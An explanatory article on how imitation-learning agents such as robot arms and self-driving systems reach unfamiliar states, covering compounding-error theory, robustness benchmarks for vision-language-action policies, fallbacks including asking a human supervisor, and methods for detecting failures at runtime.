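# What an imitation agent should do in unfamiliar states: follow its model, act at random, or ask a human

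## How an imitation agent reaches states its data do not cover

Imitation learning trains an agent, such as a robot arm or a self-driving car, on recordings of someone doing the task well. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that engineers often find it easier and safer to show a behaviour than to program it or express it as a reward for the agent to maximise. But recordings cover only some of the situations an agent will meet. In the others it has no example to copy, so somebody has to decide in advance what it should do.

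### Learning by copying

A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, as far as its sensors register it. For a car, this is the camera image and perhaps the speed. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as turning the wheel by some angle. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *expert* supplies the behaviour to copy. It is usually a person. It can also be a program, such as one too slow to run in real time (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*).

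The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats the recording as a set of examples, each a pair $(s, a)$ of a state and the action the expert took in it. An engineer chooses a model, usually a neural network, and a loss, a number that grows with the distance between the model's action $\pi(s)$ and the expert's action $a$. A training algorithm then adjusts the model until the average loss over all the pairs is small.

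So far this is ordinary supervised learning, as used to train a photo classifier on labelled images. But a classifier's mistake does not affect the next photograph it sees, whereas a driving policy's mistake moves the car and so changes the next image. The training average covers only states the expert visited, and statisticians call the resulting mismatch between training and deployment *covariate shift*. An *unfamiliar state*, or out-of-distribution state, is one so unlike the expert's data that the data do not determine the right action.

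### Drifting away from the demonstrations

Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, an early self-driving system at Carnegie Mellon University. Its small neural network learned to steer a converted van from about five minutes of a person's driving. Pomerleau saw that because a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, the recordings would contain no examples of returning to it. The network would need such examples because it would sometimes stray when driving alone.

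Pomerleau used software to generate the missing training examples. It shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side or to point up to 6 degrees off its heading. It paired each new image with the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for. Pomerleau could compute both the images and the correct steering because he knew the camera's position relative to the ground. This method doesn't work for many other tasks. For example, nobody can use geometry to work out what a kitchen looks like after a robot has knocked over a jug, or what the expert would have done next.

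Without that kind of help, each error makes further errors more likely. If a cloned policy steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from an angle that is rarer in the recordings, so the next command is a little less reliable and the van drifts further. This is *compounding error*, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the task's length. The same thing happens to robot hands. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned grasp, after which the robot's observations may resemble nothing in its training data.

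*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a worse version of this problem, which arises when the policy can use its own previous action as an input. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so the last action in the recordings predicts the next one almost perfectly, and the network comes to rely on it. If the policy then brakes by mistake, that action leads it to brake again. Testing the policy on held-out recordings gives little warning of this, because those recordings also come from states the expert visited.

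### When the world has changed

An agent can also reach states its data do not cover without making any mistake. For example, road works may close a lane, someone may put a new object on the table, or a gripper's pads may wear down. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, distinguish such changes from policy error. Disturbances, an imperfect model of the machine and uncertainty about the starting position all change which states an agent meets, even if it copies its expert perfectly.

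A change that looks small to a person can put the agent in an unfamiliar state. On one poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, ALVINN learned to steer largely by the ditch. When the van drove the other way, the ditch was on the left, and Pomerleau watched the van swerve from side to side. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he reported that an earlier network, trained on synthetic images of gentler roads, had trouble at a sharp curve.

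Modern policies learn from far more data, but their success rates still fall when conditions change. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. It builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks on which the best open models succeed more than 90% of the time. The benchmark keeps the tasks the same but changes the robot's hardware and set-up in five steps, from everyday drift to a markedly different installation. Across eight models, success fell from 93% to 77% at the middle step and to 51% at the last. Moving the fixed camera reduced success the most, to 45% by the middle step. For each altered condition, the team checked that at least one model or a controller that knew about the fault could succeed, so impossible tasks do not explain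 the drop.

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 22 kinds of disturbance to seven models, whose success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. New objects were among the milder disturbances. On average, the models kept 78% of their normal success with a distracting object in the scene, 70% with altered object dynamics, and 33% with part of the camera's view blocked.

The benchmark results differ on the effect of noise in the robot's reported position. Cui and colleagues found that noise in the arm's reported position did not reduce the policies' performance, while Chen and colleagues found that noise in the hand's reported position was one of the most damaging disturbances. Two models appear in both studies, so the difference probably comes from how each team added the noise or prepared the models. It seems hard to predict from first principles which changes a given policy will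 tolerate. Both sets of results come from simulations that applied one disturbance at a time.

A change in the environment and the agent's own errors can reinforce each other. When the calibration between camera and arm is off, every command misses slightly. A policy that outputs small relative movements can accumulate those misses, while one that outputs an absolute target position gets repeated chances to correct them. Cui and colleagues hypothesize that this is why X-VLA, which outputs absolute positions, lost less than a percentage point under miscalibration, while OpenVLA-OFT, which started from about the same level, fell from 97% to 67%.

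### Why more demonstrations shrink the gap without closing it

Recording more expert data is sometimes enough. Spencer and colleagues distinguish cases by whether the model can represent the expert's policy exactly and whether the expert ever visits the states the agent will reach. If the model can represent the policy, training on plentiful data drives the error to zero, so the agent does not drift. In that case they advise collecting as much data as possible, and they found that the benchmarks then in common use were of this easy kind.

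When the model can only approximate the expert, some error remains however long the recording, and its effect depends on which states it leads the agent into. If the expert passes through every state at least occasionally, the data contain some examples of recovery. Spencer and colleagues speculate that this is common in practice. But if the agent will reach states that the expert never enters, it has effectively nothing to learn from there, and more recordings of the same kind don't help. For example, a recording of flawless lane-keeping contains no examples of returning to the lane, whether it lasts ten hours or ten thousand.

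Covering every state takes many demonstrations even in toy problems. Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, in *Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations*, used a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, with five possible places for the passenger (one of them inside the taxi) and four destinations. That makes 500 states, and each further variable multiplies the number. They gave an agent 150 demonstrations and had it call for help in any state missing from them, and it still called in 60% of test episodes.

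In a second task, which involved steering around walls, the expert started, by design, in the same half of the map as its goal. The clone's performance levelled off below the expert's. When the expert could start anywhere, the clone came close to expert performance after about 1,000 demonstrations. The comparison is small, but it fits the theory that demonstrations have to cover the states the agent will reach.

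Recorded data do not cover later changes unless somebody anticipates them. In tests by Cui and colleagues, OFT-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on altered scenes and images, scored 79% when the fixed camera moved, compared with 59% for OpenVLA-OFT. The extra training included that kind of change but not miscalibration, which leaves the images untouched. Under miscalibration, OFT-Plus scored 66% and OpenVLA-OFT 67%.

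### The dilemma

The agent will therefore meet some unfamiliar states in use, and it needs a *fallback*, meaning something to do when it has no reliable learned action. Ponnambalam and colleagues set out three options in a 2020 workshop paper and restated them at a conference in 2021. The agent can follow its "potentially very incorrect model", take random actions, or call on a *supervisor*, a human who advises it or takes over while it runs. They grant that human intervention is effective, but it compromises the autonomy that the system was built to have.

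An agent with a neural network follows its model by default, because the network returns an action for any input, including an image unlike anything in its training. An agent that only looks up recorded states finds no entry for a new state and has to do something else. The taxi agent called for help so often because it was of the second type.

The choice is difficult only under certain assumptions, and Ponnambalam and colleagues state four. The deployed agent may not explore, so it cannot find out by trial what works. Nobody can reset it to a known starting point. Nobody knows a safe policy for states outside the demonstrations, or the agent could switch to it. The supervisor's time is very valuable, so the agent cannot ask whenever it is in doubt. Relaxing any of these assumptions makes the problem easier. For example, a robot that a worker can lift back to its starting point has a much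 easier problem than a car in traffic. Taken strictly, the ban on exploration also rules out random action, so in their setting the agent must either follow a model that may be wrong or ask the supervisor.

Two other fallbacks try to avoid that choice. The agent can head back towards familiar states, or it can stop, perhaps until someone can reset it. Ponnambalam and colleagues compare heading back to looking for a shop you have visited before when road works force you off the route you know. You first find your way back to a familiar street, then follow your memory from there. Their method, RECO, plans such a return using only the demonstrations. Stopping works only if standing still is safe, which may be true for an arm above an empty table but isn't for a car in a motorway lane.

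### Asking during training and asking in deployment

Researchers use "querying the expert" to describe two different situations, one of which is collecting data during training. The best-known procedure for this is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Gammelli and colleagues describe as a loop. The agent runs its current policy, mistakes included, and the expert then gives the right action for each state it visited. Engineers add these pairs to the data, retrain the policy and run it again. The agent therefore learns correct actions for the states it reaches itself, which ALVINN's driver could not teach by driving well. In this simple form, the expert's answers do not change the run that produced the states, so the agent should run where its mistakes do little harm.

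In deployment, an agent asks its supervisor in order to avoid harm, and the supervisor's action immediately replaces the agent's. The taxi agent asks in this way. Its policy is fixed, so it doesn't learn from the answer and will ask again if it returns to the same state the next day.

Many methods ask a human for help both to prevent an immediate failure and to collect training data. In the confidence-based scheme that Gammelli and colleagues present, the agent estimates at each step how reliable its policy is. If the estimate falls below a threshold, or if the expert sees a need to intervene, the expert provides the action, and the agent stores it for retraining, which can make later requests less likely. This makes studies harder to compare, because a low number of requests is a good sign in a finished agent but may mean only that an agent still in training has missed chances to learn.

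An expert who labels states while the agent drives has to name steering angles quickly for a car that does not respond to them, which is one reason Spencer and colleagues give for calling online querying impractical in many settings. A supervisor who takes over during deployment feels the car respond, but has to be available and aware of the situation when the agent needs help.

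## Following the learned model anyway

An agent with no fallback follows its model even in states unlike any in its recordings. How much harm this does depends on how often the model errs and, even more, on what happens after an error.

### How the cost of one mistake grows

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the best-known bound on that cost. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 (best) and 1 (worst), and the clone picks a different action from the expert with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step in the states the expert visits. The clone's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

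A short argument shows where the square comes from. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it has met only states that the expert meets. The chance that the first mistake falls on step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the clone's error rate at that step in the expert's states. After that, the argument assumes that the clone never recovers and pays the full cost of 1 on that step and every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. Writing $J$ for expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ for the clone and $\pi^*$ for the expert:

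$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 50$, the expected extra cost would be $50 \times 0.001 = 0.05$ if each mistake affected only its own step. With compounding it can reach $50^2 \times 0.001 = 2.5$, which is 50 times as much. This happens if the clone's only hard choice comes on the first step, where it chooses wrongly in 5% of episodes and then loses all 50 steps. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the middle sum above comes to about 1.3. Doubling the task to 100 steps doubles the non-compounding cost to 0.1 and quadruples the bound to 10.

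A tighter proof would not remove the quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use must rely on its own previous prediction. With the same numbers, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 1.2 expected mistakes in 50 steps.

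The bound assumes that the agent cannot recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues also show when the extra cost grows only linearly in $T$. If the agent errs at rate $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself, and one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert acts from then on, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. On a wide, empty road, a good driver corrects a small swerve within a few steps, so $u$ is small. After a robot drops a glass, every remaining step of the task may add to the cost, so $u$ may be large. Behaviour cloning does not ensure a low error rate in the states the agent reaches itself, so DAgger collects the expert's answers there.

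### Discrete choices and continuous commands

Later theory gave a milder result for agents with discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, and a harsher one for others. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) credits Foster and colleagues with showing in 2024 that, in the discrete case, a longer task may do no harm if the engineer trains with the log loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the expert's action.

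Summed over an episode, the log loss measures how probable the model makes the expert's whole sequence of actions. Training therefore works directly to reduce $\delta$, the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in the episode. If the total penalty in an episode is at most $R$, the clone's expected penalty exceeds the expert's by at most $R\delta$. When the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite set of candidate policies, $\delta$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations and does not depend on the episode length $T$. For the bound on the extra penalty to be independent of $T$ as well, $R$ must not grow with the length of the task, and the agent must reuse one policy at every step so that a longer task doesn't give it more to learn.

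This is compatible with the 2010 bound. In the example above, the clone departs from the expert in at most 5% of episodes. If each lost step costs 1, then $R = 50$ and the extra cost is at most 2.5. For the same behavior, if the whole task counts as a single success or failure, then $R = 1$ and the extra cost is at most 0.05. The 2024 result adds that the 5% need not rise as the task gets longer.

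The harsher result concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles and joint movements. Both earlier results depend on the clone often choosing exactly the expert's action, which it almost never does when actions are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a learner given $n$ exact samples of a smooth function. Its average error can fall to about $1/n$ while its chance of predicting the true value exactly stays at zero. By the 2010 definition, such a clone errs at every step, so $\varepsilon = 1$ and the bound is useless. Rounding the actions to a grid restores exact matches, but the rounding errors can compound.

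They go on to prove that small errors can grow exponentially even in systems that look forgiving. In their problems the effect of any push dies away at an exponential rate, both when the system runs alone and when the expert controls it. The expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. A learner can get its error on expert states down to some small $\varepsilon_n$ with $n$ demonstrations. But if it has to return a "simple" policy, there is always some problem in the family on which its error in use is at least a constant times

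$$\min\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $L$ and $M$ limit how sharply the policy can change. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 11 after 50 steps and about 130 after 100. A policy is simple in this sense if it is smooth, looks only at the current state, and either has no randomness or adds the same random noise everywhere.

The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it steady but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Sending no commands would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore destabilises one of the two systems. This result depends on the learner not knowing how its system responds to commands, because a learner that knew could rule out the destabilising policies.

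The theorem does not cover several common practices, because each breaks one of its conditions. With *action chunking*, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before observing the state again. A *diffusion policy* builds its action by refining random noise, so its randomness can differ from state to state. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain behaviour cloning works if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and more varied data as remedies. If the system is unstable on its own and the data are not spread out, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponentially growing error in the worst case.

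Simchowitz and colleagues tried these methods in a simulation of one of their hard systems. Plain behaviour cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Sending random commands or none produced larger errors at the start, but those errors did not build up, and both approaches ended with smaller errors than every learned policy. This shows that a learned action can be worse than an uninformed one, but the simulated system settles when left alone, so the result is weak evidence about a car at speed.

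### What a network outputs far from its data

None of these theorems describes what a network will do in an unfamiliar state. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that outputs tended to drift towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. Engineers have often assumed instead that networks behave erratically and with high confidence on such inputs. The constant was usually close to the best single answer the network could give without using its input. For a classifier, that best answer is the frequency of each label in the training data.

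They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and several network designs. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training set. The main network's outputs were closer to the constant when the two sets were easier to tell apart. Their explanation is that a trained network's layers respond strongly to only a few directions in the data. An unfamiliar input lies mostly outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed bias terms determine the output. The pattern failed in some cases, including images altered to fool the network.

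Whether the constant is safe depends on what the engineer trained the network to predict. Kang and colleagues set up a task in which naming an image correctly scored 1 point, naming it wrongly lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. One network learned to predict the points for each choice. A blind guess among ten classes scores −3.5 on average, so the constant favoured abstaining, and this network abstained more as the images got noisier. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the correct class, almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct class in its training data.

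A cloned policy is more like the ordinary classifier, because the constant it drifts towards depends on what the expert did. Kang and colleagues did not test imitation learning but named it as a next step, so the following examples are extrapolations. A driving policy trained with squared error would drift towards the average steering angle, which is roughly straight ahead and therefore dangerous in a bend. A robot arm's behaviour would depend largely on how the engineer encodes its actions. If an action is a small relative movement, the average may be close to zero, and the arm would slow down. If an action is an absolute target position, the arm would head for the middle of its usual workspace, even if something is in the way.

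### Copying the expert's confidence

Even in fairly familiar states, a clone can act more confidently than its information justifies. The essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* attributes this to the expert knowing things the agent doesn't. Suppose an expert knows from an earlier conversation which of two doors is unlocked, and walks straight to it. The recording shows the walk but leaves out the conversation. Because the expert never checked the doors, the agent also learns to walk straight to one without checking, even though it doesn't know which is unlocked.

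In symbols, let $x$ be what the agent observes and $z$ what only the expert knows. The best imitation of the expert's action $a$ is

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,z)$$

Sampling an action from this formula is equivalent to guessing $z$ and then acting as if the guess were certain. If two doors are equally likely to be the right one, the agent walks to the wrong one half the time. An agent trained with squared error could do worse and head for the wall between them.

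The same thing happens with requests for help. An expert who knows the job well seldom asks questions, so a clone of that expert seldom asks either, however little it knows. The essay adds that the two can differ in skill as well as in knowledge. If an expert is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, a clone that is bad at arithmetic will use one too rarely. A clone that knows more than its expert gathers information it does not need, which is wasteful but usually less dangerous.

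The essay cites the invented facts of the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 as a case of the same problem, but it offers no measurements. Its argument is weakest when the agent's sensors capture everything the expert used. The argument is also about the action the agent takes, and the probabilities behind that action may still be informative. In the door example, the model gives each door 50%, so an engineer who can read those numbers can see that the model is uncertain. Whether such signals are reliable enough to act on is part of the problem of detecting unfamiliar states. The essay suggests further training by reinforcement learning, since an overconfident agent earns less reward, but a badly chosen reward can teach the agent other bad habits.

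### Robot policies in altered scenes

Robot tests show that following a learned model can fail in unfamiliar states. The standard tests in the LIBERO benchmark reuse the training tasks, with starting positions changed so little that a person can hardly see the difference. Three vision-language-action models scored above 90% on these tests. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ran them for 50 episodes per task with larger changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings. With the objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on one group of tasks, while the newer π0.5 scored 38%.

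The individual failures reveal more than the averages. When Zhou and colleagues told a robot to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket but replaced the bottle with a tin of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it made almost the same movement as before. They conclude that the models replay memorised movements. This differs from the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues describe, probably because a scene with one bottle missing still looks much like the training images.

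In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, applied one at a time. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97% of the time in unaltered scenes, 92% with a new background, 86% under different lighting and 77% with a new object layout. Its success rate fell to 60% with the fixed camera in a new position and to 37% with the arm starting in a different pose. π0's success rate fell from 94% to 16% with the new camera position and to 7% with the new starting pose.

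Part of this resilience came from the camera on the robot's wrist, which stayed in place when the fixed camera moved. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera scored only 17% in that test. The resilience to reworded instructions was less reassuring, because it came from ignoring the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction at all, and when Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero.

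π0 kept 70% under the layout changes in *LIBERO-Plus*, yet scored zero when objects moved in *LIBERO-PRO*. The two tests measure different things. The layout category in *LIBERO-Plus* includes scenes that merely contain extra objects, which many models handled well. Distance matters too: in *LIBERO-PRO*, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, while π0.5 held out to about 0.4. Chen and colleagues saw a similar gradient with the camera. As they increased the shift in three steps, the success rate of a model called GR00T N1.7 went from 63% to 46% to 29%.

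*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) extends the earlier benchmark to 17 policies. It tests 22 kinds of changes made before a run and 20 kinds made during a run, across eight tasks. Reviewers watched repeated runs of every altered task to check that it was still possible. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for six of the policies.

| Policy | Unaltered | Changed before the run | Changed during the run |
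|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |

Changes during the run lowered success rates by an average of 26.5 percentage points across all 17 policies. Scores in unaltered scenes were a poor guide to how the policies ranked in altered ones. FastWAM scored higher than π0.5 in unaltered scenes but lower in both kinds of test, those with changes made before the run and those with changes made during it. Performance on one kind of test also didn't predict performance on the other. When the place where LingBot-VA had to put an object was changed before the task began, it succeeded 57% of the time, but only 29% when that place moved during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded 6% of the time when the change came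 before the task and 61% when it came during the task. One change to how the robot executes its commands left 15 of the policies at 5% or below, while X-VLA stayed at 72% and LingBot-VA at 87%.

Extra training on altered scenes again did little against new alterations. Under the changes made before a run, OpenVLA-OFT+, trained on data from *LIBERO-Plus*, succeeded in 59.2% of runs on average, compared with 58.9% for OpenVLA-OFT. All these tests ran in simulation, and mostly on short tabletop tasks. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) sets out a similar test for long household tasks, with changes of graded severity. Success rates also don't measure how bad a failure is, since grasping at air and knocking over a full jug each count as one failed episode.

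### Drift in language-model agents

Agents that act through text can drift in the same way. An agent repairing a program reads files, edits them and runs tests over dozens of turns, and each turn adds to the text it works from. If it edits the wrong file early, every later decision is based on a history that contains the error. Recordings of a stronger model doing the job well contain few histories with such errors.

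Researchers at Scale AI studied this problem in software-engineering agents and proposed *on-policy expert corrections*. The agent in training starts a task, and partway through, a stronger model takes over and finishes it. The agent then trains on the stronger model's part of the work. The researchers found that this worked better than training only on tasks the stronger model had completed from start to finish.

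The method adapts DAgger, but the expert takes control instead of only labelling the agent's states, so the data show the whole recovery. It requires a stronger model to learn from and applies only during training. Once deployed, the agent still follows its model, although more of the states it reaches through its own mistakes are familiar.

### When following the model is good enough

The main advantage of following the learned model is that it uses no human time. The agent never waits for an answer, and nobody has to watch it. How much this saves compared with asking depends on how valuable the supervisor's time is and how serious a failure would be, but for a robot sorting parcels overnight, the savings may be reason enough to follow the model.

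The other argument is that the model is often right, and newer models are right more often. In the 2025 tests by Fei and colleagues, none of the ten models scored much above 50% when the arm started in a new pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a policy that scores 96% with new starting poses and 88% across all seven kinds of change, compared with 98% in unaltered scenes. Its developers fine-tuned it only on LIBERO's official demonstrations. NEO-VLA, the policy in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), scores 94.5% under camera changes, where most of the earlier models failed. The policies' own developers reported these figures. If they hold up elsewhere, an agent that stopped or called for help at every altered scene would mostly interrupt work it could have finished.

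It is hard to know in advance which changes a model can handle. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that scored 88% with noisy camera images, the best of the models compared and almost as high as its score on unaltered scenes. When the camera moved, the same policy scored 10%. An engineer who had tested it only with noise could reasonably have let it run unattended, unaware that it would usually fail if the camera moved.

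## How an agent can tell that a state is unfamiliar

An agent needs a trigger for every fallback except following its model. Usually, it computes a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers test such a detector on runs whose outcomes they know. *Recall* is the share of failed runs in which the detector raised an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of successful runs in which it did. Neither figure is enough alone, because a detector that always raises an alarm has perfect recall but a false-alarm rate of 100%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm, and guessing gives 50%.

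These measures count failures rather than unfamiliar states. An agent can succeed in a state unlike its training data and fail in a familiar one, so even a perfect measure of novelty could raise false alarms and miss some failures.

### Distance, disagreement and prediction error

The simplest signal is the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded one. The taxi agent used a crude version, in which a state was either in the demonstrations or not. Two camera images almost never match exactly, so engineers usually pass each image through a trained network first. The result is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar scenes. If $\phi(s)$ is the embedding of state $s$ and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the recorded states, the score is

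$$d(s)=\min_i \lVert \phi(s)-\phi(s_i)\rVert$$

A large distance shows that a state is new, but not whether the policy can handle it. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested scores of this kind on two simulated robots closing a box. When the box had an unusual size or shape, scores based on three different embeddings flagged every run, whether it failed or succeeded.

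*Ensemble disagreement* compares actions instead of states. An engineer trains several policies on the same recordings, each from different random starting weights, and uses the spread of their actions as the score. The policies learn roughly the same action in well-covered states, but nothing in training makes their actions match elsewhere. The main weakness is that the policies can all choose the same wrong action. Kang and colleagues found that a network's output drifts towards a constant far from its training data. Policies trained on the same data might drift towards the same constant, in which case the spread would shrink in the strangest states.

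*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a signal of this kind as one of its baselines. The signal tracked changes in the disagreement among three policies that picked up a surgical needle in simulation. It detected 19 of 20 runs in which the robot dropped the needle, but none of the 20 in which the needle slipped.

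*Random network distillation* measures novelty without searching through the recordings. The engineer creates a network $g$ with random weights and never trains it, then trains a second network $f$ to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on familiar states. Because $f$ is trained only on those states, its error $\lVert f(s)-g(s)\rVert$ is usually larger in unfamiliar ones.

In *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) used this error to decide when an agent in training should call its expert. In their method, RND-DAgger, the agent acts until the error exceeds twice its average on the training data. The expert then takes over until the error has stayed below the threshold for a set number of steps, 30 in a racing game and 5 in the other two tasks. RND-DAgger retrains both the policy and $f$ after each round, so states the expert has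 just demonstrated should no longer trigger a call.

Ensemble-DAgger, which was compared with RND-DAgger, calls the expert when an ensemble disagrees or when its action differs too much from the expert's. The second check needs an action from the expert at every step, which is a heavy demand on a person. In a racing game, RND-DAgger handed control to the expert 368 times and Ensemble-DAgger did so 18,391 times, but the trained agents completed similar shares of their laps, about 94% and 95%. In a maze, RND-DAgger's agent reached the goal 72% of the time and Ensemble-DAgger's agent 63%.

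The experts in these tests were programs, but Biré and colleagues also ran the racing game with a human expert. RND-DAgger did about as well as a method in which the person watches throughout and decides when to step in, and it took less of the person's time.

Like distance, this error depends only on the state. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested it on its own in a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block. It raised alarms almost as soon as a run began, and its balanced accuracy was 55%, little better than guessing.

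### Plans that contradict each other

Policies that use action chunking often plan again before they have finished a chunk. If a plan covers steps 0 to 15 and the robot plans again at step 8, both plans cover steps 8 to 15. A policy that is working well should plan roughly the same actions for those steps both times. A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right may hit it.

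Agia turns this into a score called STAC. At each planning moment, the computer samples many plans from the policy. It then measures the distance $D$ between the new set of plans and the previous one over the steps that both cover, and adds up these distances during the run:

$$\eta=\sum_j D(P_j,\,P_{j+1})$$

Here $P_j$ is the set of plans sampled at the $j$-th planning moment, cut down to the shared steps. The comparison uses sets because a policy with two good options may pick a different one each time by chance, which would make single plans look inconsistent when nothing was wrong. Of the methods tested on the block-pushing task, only STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90%.

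STAC can miss a robot that is consistently wrong. A policy that steadily carries an object to the wrong place, or stalls and keeps planning to stay still, produces matching plans. In tests where most failures were of this sort, STAC's recall was 44%.

Römer and colleagues instead measure how scattered the plans are at a single moment. They divide the space of predicted gripper positions into cells and count the share $p_c$ of sampled plans that falls in each cell. They compute the entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$, for each future step and add the results. If 16 plans split evenly between two cells, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the cells are, and if each plan lands in its own cell, the entropy is 4 bits. Variance would give a high score to a policy with two clear options, such as grasping a cup from the side or from above, even though either would work.

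### Judging progress and reading internal features

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can look for the stalled or misdirected robots that STAC misses. In Agia's set-up, the model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the run is fine or failing. Given only a single image, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, flagged every box-closing run. With the video, its recall was 77% and its false-alarm rate 9%. An answer took 14 seconds on average. Newer models may do better, but Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller and more recent one, caught only about a fifth of the failures on the surgical tasks and flagged 13% to 16% of the successful runs, depending on the camera.

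The remaining signal comes from inside the policy. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small network that takes as input the features from which a vision-language-action model produces its actions, and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1 at each step. Unlike the signals described so far, this one requires failed runs for training. Labelling when each run went wrong would be laborious, so they train the network using only labels for whether each run as a whole failed.

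An earlier method marked every step of a failed run as a failure, including the many steps before anything had gone wrong. Park and colleagues avoid this with two training rules. The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful run by a margin $m$, so training reduces

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m-\max_t s_t^{\text{fail}}+\max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\bigr)$$

The second rule treats the sharpest rise in the score within a failed run as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. A detector trained this way can miss kinds of failure unlike any in its training runs. A team may also be unable to collect failed runs if its robot could hurt someone.

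### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Any measure of unfamiliarity needs a threshold that triggers an alarm. Biré and colleagues used a multiple of the average training score and chose the multiple by trial and error. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from a batch of successful runs and gives a guarantee about false alarms.

Suppose an engineer records 19 successful runs and notes the highest score in each. The three largest of these peaks are 3.1, 3.4 and 4.0. If the next successful run is of the same kind as the first 19, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. Only one of those places is above 4.0. A threshold of 4.0 therefore gives a false alarm in at most 1 successful run in 20, or 5%. An engineer who accepts 10% can lower the threshold to 3.4. In general, with $N$ runs and an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th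 smallest peak, where

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

Huang and colleagues calibrated their detector in this way, with 19 runs per task and $\alpha = 0.05$.

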